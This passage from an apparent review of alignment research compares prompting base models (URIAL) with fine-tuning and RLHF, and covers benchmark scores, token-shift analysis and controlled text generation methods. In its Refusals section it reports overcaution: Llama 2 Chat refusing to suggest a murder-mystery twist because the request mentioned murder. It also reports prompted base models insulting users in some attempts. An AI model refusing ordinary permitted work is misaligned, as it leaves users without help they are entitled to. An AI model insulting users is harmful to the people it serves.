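|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
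| Base model, retrieved examples | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Base model, URIAL with eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the tuned versions. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, and its instruction-tuned version averaged 4.44. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 4.74 with URIAL, and its RLHF version averaged 4.67. A different set of three examples gave Mistral almost the same score, so the prompt was less sensitive to its examples than the GPT-3 prompts for classifying film reviews had been.

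The judges, ChatGPT and GPT-4, may have favoured URIAL somewhat because its examples copied ChatGPT's style. Lin and colleagues checked the scores against human comparisons and found 87.8% agreement. They did not recommend replacing fine-tuning with URIAL in every case, and the prompted models were weak at mathematics and programming.

### How many words does fine-tuning change?

A token-by-token comparison of tuned and base models led Lin and colleagues to try URIAL. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat answer 1,000 requests with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed most related to style and safety, such as "However", "Thank" and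 "sorry", while words that carried facts mostly stayed the same.

The researchers took this as evidence that fine-tuning is "superficial", meaning that it teaches a model a manner of answering and adds little knowledge. The percentages make the change sound smaller than it is. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three, and any of them could change the rest of the answer. A single "sorry", for example, can turn an answer into a refusal. The test also favored the base model, because it chose each token after reading text the tuned model had written.

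### The second question in a conversation

Lin and colleagues wrote that URIAL could handle longer conversations, but supported this with a case study and no scores. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) measured this with MT-Bench, in which the model answers a question and then a follow-up. (Hao Zhao, the first author, is not the Zhao who led the calibration study described earlier.) GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

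| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (v0.1) | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned model on the first answer only for Mistral and the larger Llama 2, both of which Lin's team had used. For the newer Llama 3 and for GPT-4, whose base version OpenAI let the researchers use, URIAL was at least one point behind on the first answer and at least three points behind on the second. Llama 3 scored slightly higher on the first answer with URIAL than Llama 2 did, but the tuned versions had improved much more.

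Each of URIAL's examples contains only one question and one answer, which partly explains the trouble with follow-up questions. When the researchers used examples with two questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score on second answers rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more examples raised it to 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version.

Comparisons with a company's finished assistant can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data, because the company trained its assistant on far more examples than fit into a prompt. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used the same examples for prompting and supervised fine-tuning, in sets of 3 to 4,000. With high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on the first answer. On the second answer, fine-tuning was clearly better, and the prompted model did worse than the base model without examples, apparently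 because it copied the pattern of a single question and answer too closely. This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning, though not necessarily RLHF, carries over to new situations better than a prompt does.

Adding more examples did not solve the problem, because first-answer scores stopped improving after 10 to 30 of them. When the researchers paired each of URIAL's questions with an answer to a different kind of question, Llama 3.1's first-answer score fell from 6.95 to 3.73, below the 6.25 it got without examples. The written rules in URIAL's system prompt, by contrast, made no significant difference. Webson and Pavlick had similarly found that, with GPT-3, examples seemed to matter more than the instruction.

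Some of URIAL's apparent success came from the decoding rule. Lin's team had used greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated tokens, much as CTRL had. With those settings, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first answer without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse when the researchers sampled more randomly, while the tuned model scored about the same whatever the settings. A test that samples this way from both models will therefore understate how well the base model can do.

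### Refusals

Prompts could get a base model to refuse harmful requests, but not reliably. *In-Context Alignment* describes a user who asked for a brutal insult full of swearing. Both the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models politely declined in one attempt and insulted the user in another. The prompt did not consistently show whether to refuse, because ChatGPT had refused two of the examples the program retrieved for this request and answered the others normally.

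URIAL was safer because one of its three examples deals with a harmful request, from a user who wants to torture a friend for stealing money. In the example, the assistant declines, comforts the user and suggests better ways to deal with the theft. With eight examples, including another about safety, Llama 2 came close to the RLHF version's perfect safety score, though its helpfulness fell slightly. The test used requests from existing collections and did not include conversations in which a user repeatedly pressed the model to comply.

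RLHF also had a fault in this comparison, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, apparently because the request mentioned murder.

### How close a base model can come

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether a base model could produce the same answers as its tuned version if it had enough help. They measured how many words two answers share:

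similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of distinct word stems in the two answers, leaving out very common words. If each answer has 100 stems and they share 50, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

Researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model examples of answers from Llama 2 Chat, the tuned model, and drew five attempts at each of 50 open-ended questions. The closest attempt had an average similarity of 0.33 to the tuned model's answer, while two answers from the tuned model to the same question had an average similarity of 0.34. On 434 questions about controversial subjects, the figures were 0.31 for the base model and 0.36 for the tuned model.

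The base model came this close only when given a summary of the answer it was supposed to write, which GPT-4 had produced from the tuned model's own reply to the same question. The researchers also compared the base model's best of five attempts with the tuned model's average. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can write such answers, but the method requires developers to first train the model they want to replace.

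With URIAL alone, the base model was still clearly less helpful than Llama 2 Chat by GPT-4's ratings. The base model scored 4.34 on the open-ended questions and 4.00 on the controversial ones, while Llama 2 Chat scored 4.94 and 4.78. The tuned model's answers were also about twice as long. Lake and colleagues found that a single answer from it often covered points that the base model made only across several attempts. On controversial questions, the base model usually argued for "yes" or "no", while the tuned model more often gave both sides.

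### Different tests, different winners

The early studies of guided decoding measured success in different ways. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, point out that GeDi's developers tested sentiment on book openings with one classifier, while others used PPLM's openings or sentences from the web, each with a different classifier. So a reader cannot tell whether a method that scored 96% in one paper is better than one that scored 90% in another.

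Lorandi and Belz ran 12 systems on the same four sets of openings and averaged the results of three classifiers. They could compare eight of their scores, from six of the systems, with published scores. Five were lower than the published scores and three were higher. The correlation between the two sets was only 0.31, which is not statistically significant with so few scores.

DExperts changed the most, falling from 95.4% to 50.5% on neutral openings. Half of the requests were for positive text and half for negative, so a system whose steering had no effect would score 50%. All three classifiers gave DExperts almost the same score, so a difference between classifiers can't explain the drop. A mistake in setting up the software is a more likely reason, so the result is poor evidence that the original claim was wrong.

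The choice of classifier mattered more for GeDi. One classifier found the right sentiment in 97.6% of its texts, and another found it in 81.0% of the same texts. GeDi's average was 91.2%, compared with 73.8% for PPLM, so GeDi again scored higher than PPLM. Comparisons within one early paper are generally more reliable than comparisons between papers, because every method was tested with the same openings and judges.

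Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised methods "consistently outperform" prompted general-purpose models, the opposite of what Ashok and Póczos had found. Lorandi and Belz's own sentiment results don't fully support that conclusion, since Llama 2 Chat with a simple instruction scored 90.7%, almost level with GeDi and well ahead of PPLM.

GeDi had a much larger lead on topics, scoring 84.0% against 55.6% for Llama 2 Chat. But the three topic classifiers were all trained on the same collection of news stories, and GeDi's guide was also trained on topics from news stories. A prompted assistant can write about business without sounding like a news report, so these classifiers may miss its topic. Ashok and Póczos had used human raters instead, who preferred the prompted text. PPLM's topic score of 72.1% is not comparable with either figure, because it covers only science and technology, the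 easiest topic for every system.

The usual measure of fluency also breaks down when prompted assistants enter the comparison. Perplexity ranked Falcon, another instruction-tuned model, near the bottom for sentiment when it had only an instruction. Lorandi and Belz also used a measure called SLOR, which allows for the fact that some words are rare:

SLOR(S) = [ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S)] / |S|

Here p_M(S) is the probability that a language model gives to the text S, p_u(S) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens without context, and |S| is its length. By this measure, Falcon came fifth of 13. Among the older methods alone, perplexity and SLOR gave almost the same ranking, so early perplexity comparisons between guided methods are less doubtful than a comparison with a modern assistant would be.

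The study had no human ratings of the outputs, and it compared systems of very different sizes. Llama 2 Chat needed about 138 gigabytes of memory, while GeDi and the GPT-2 model it steered needed about 9. Llama took 1.9 seconds to write a text with the requested sentiment, GeDi took 2.8 and PPLM took 37. GeDi was still a sensible choice for a developer who had little computing power and only needed to control whether text was positive or negative.
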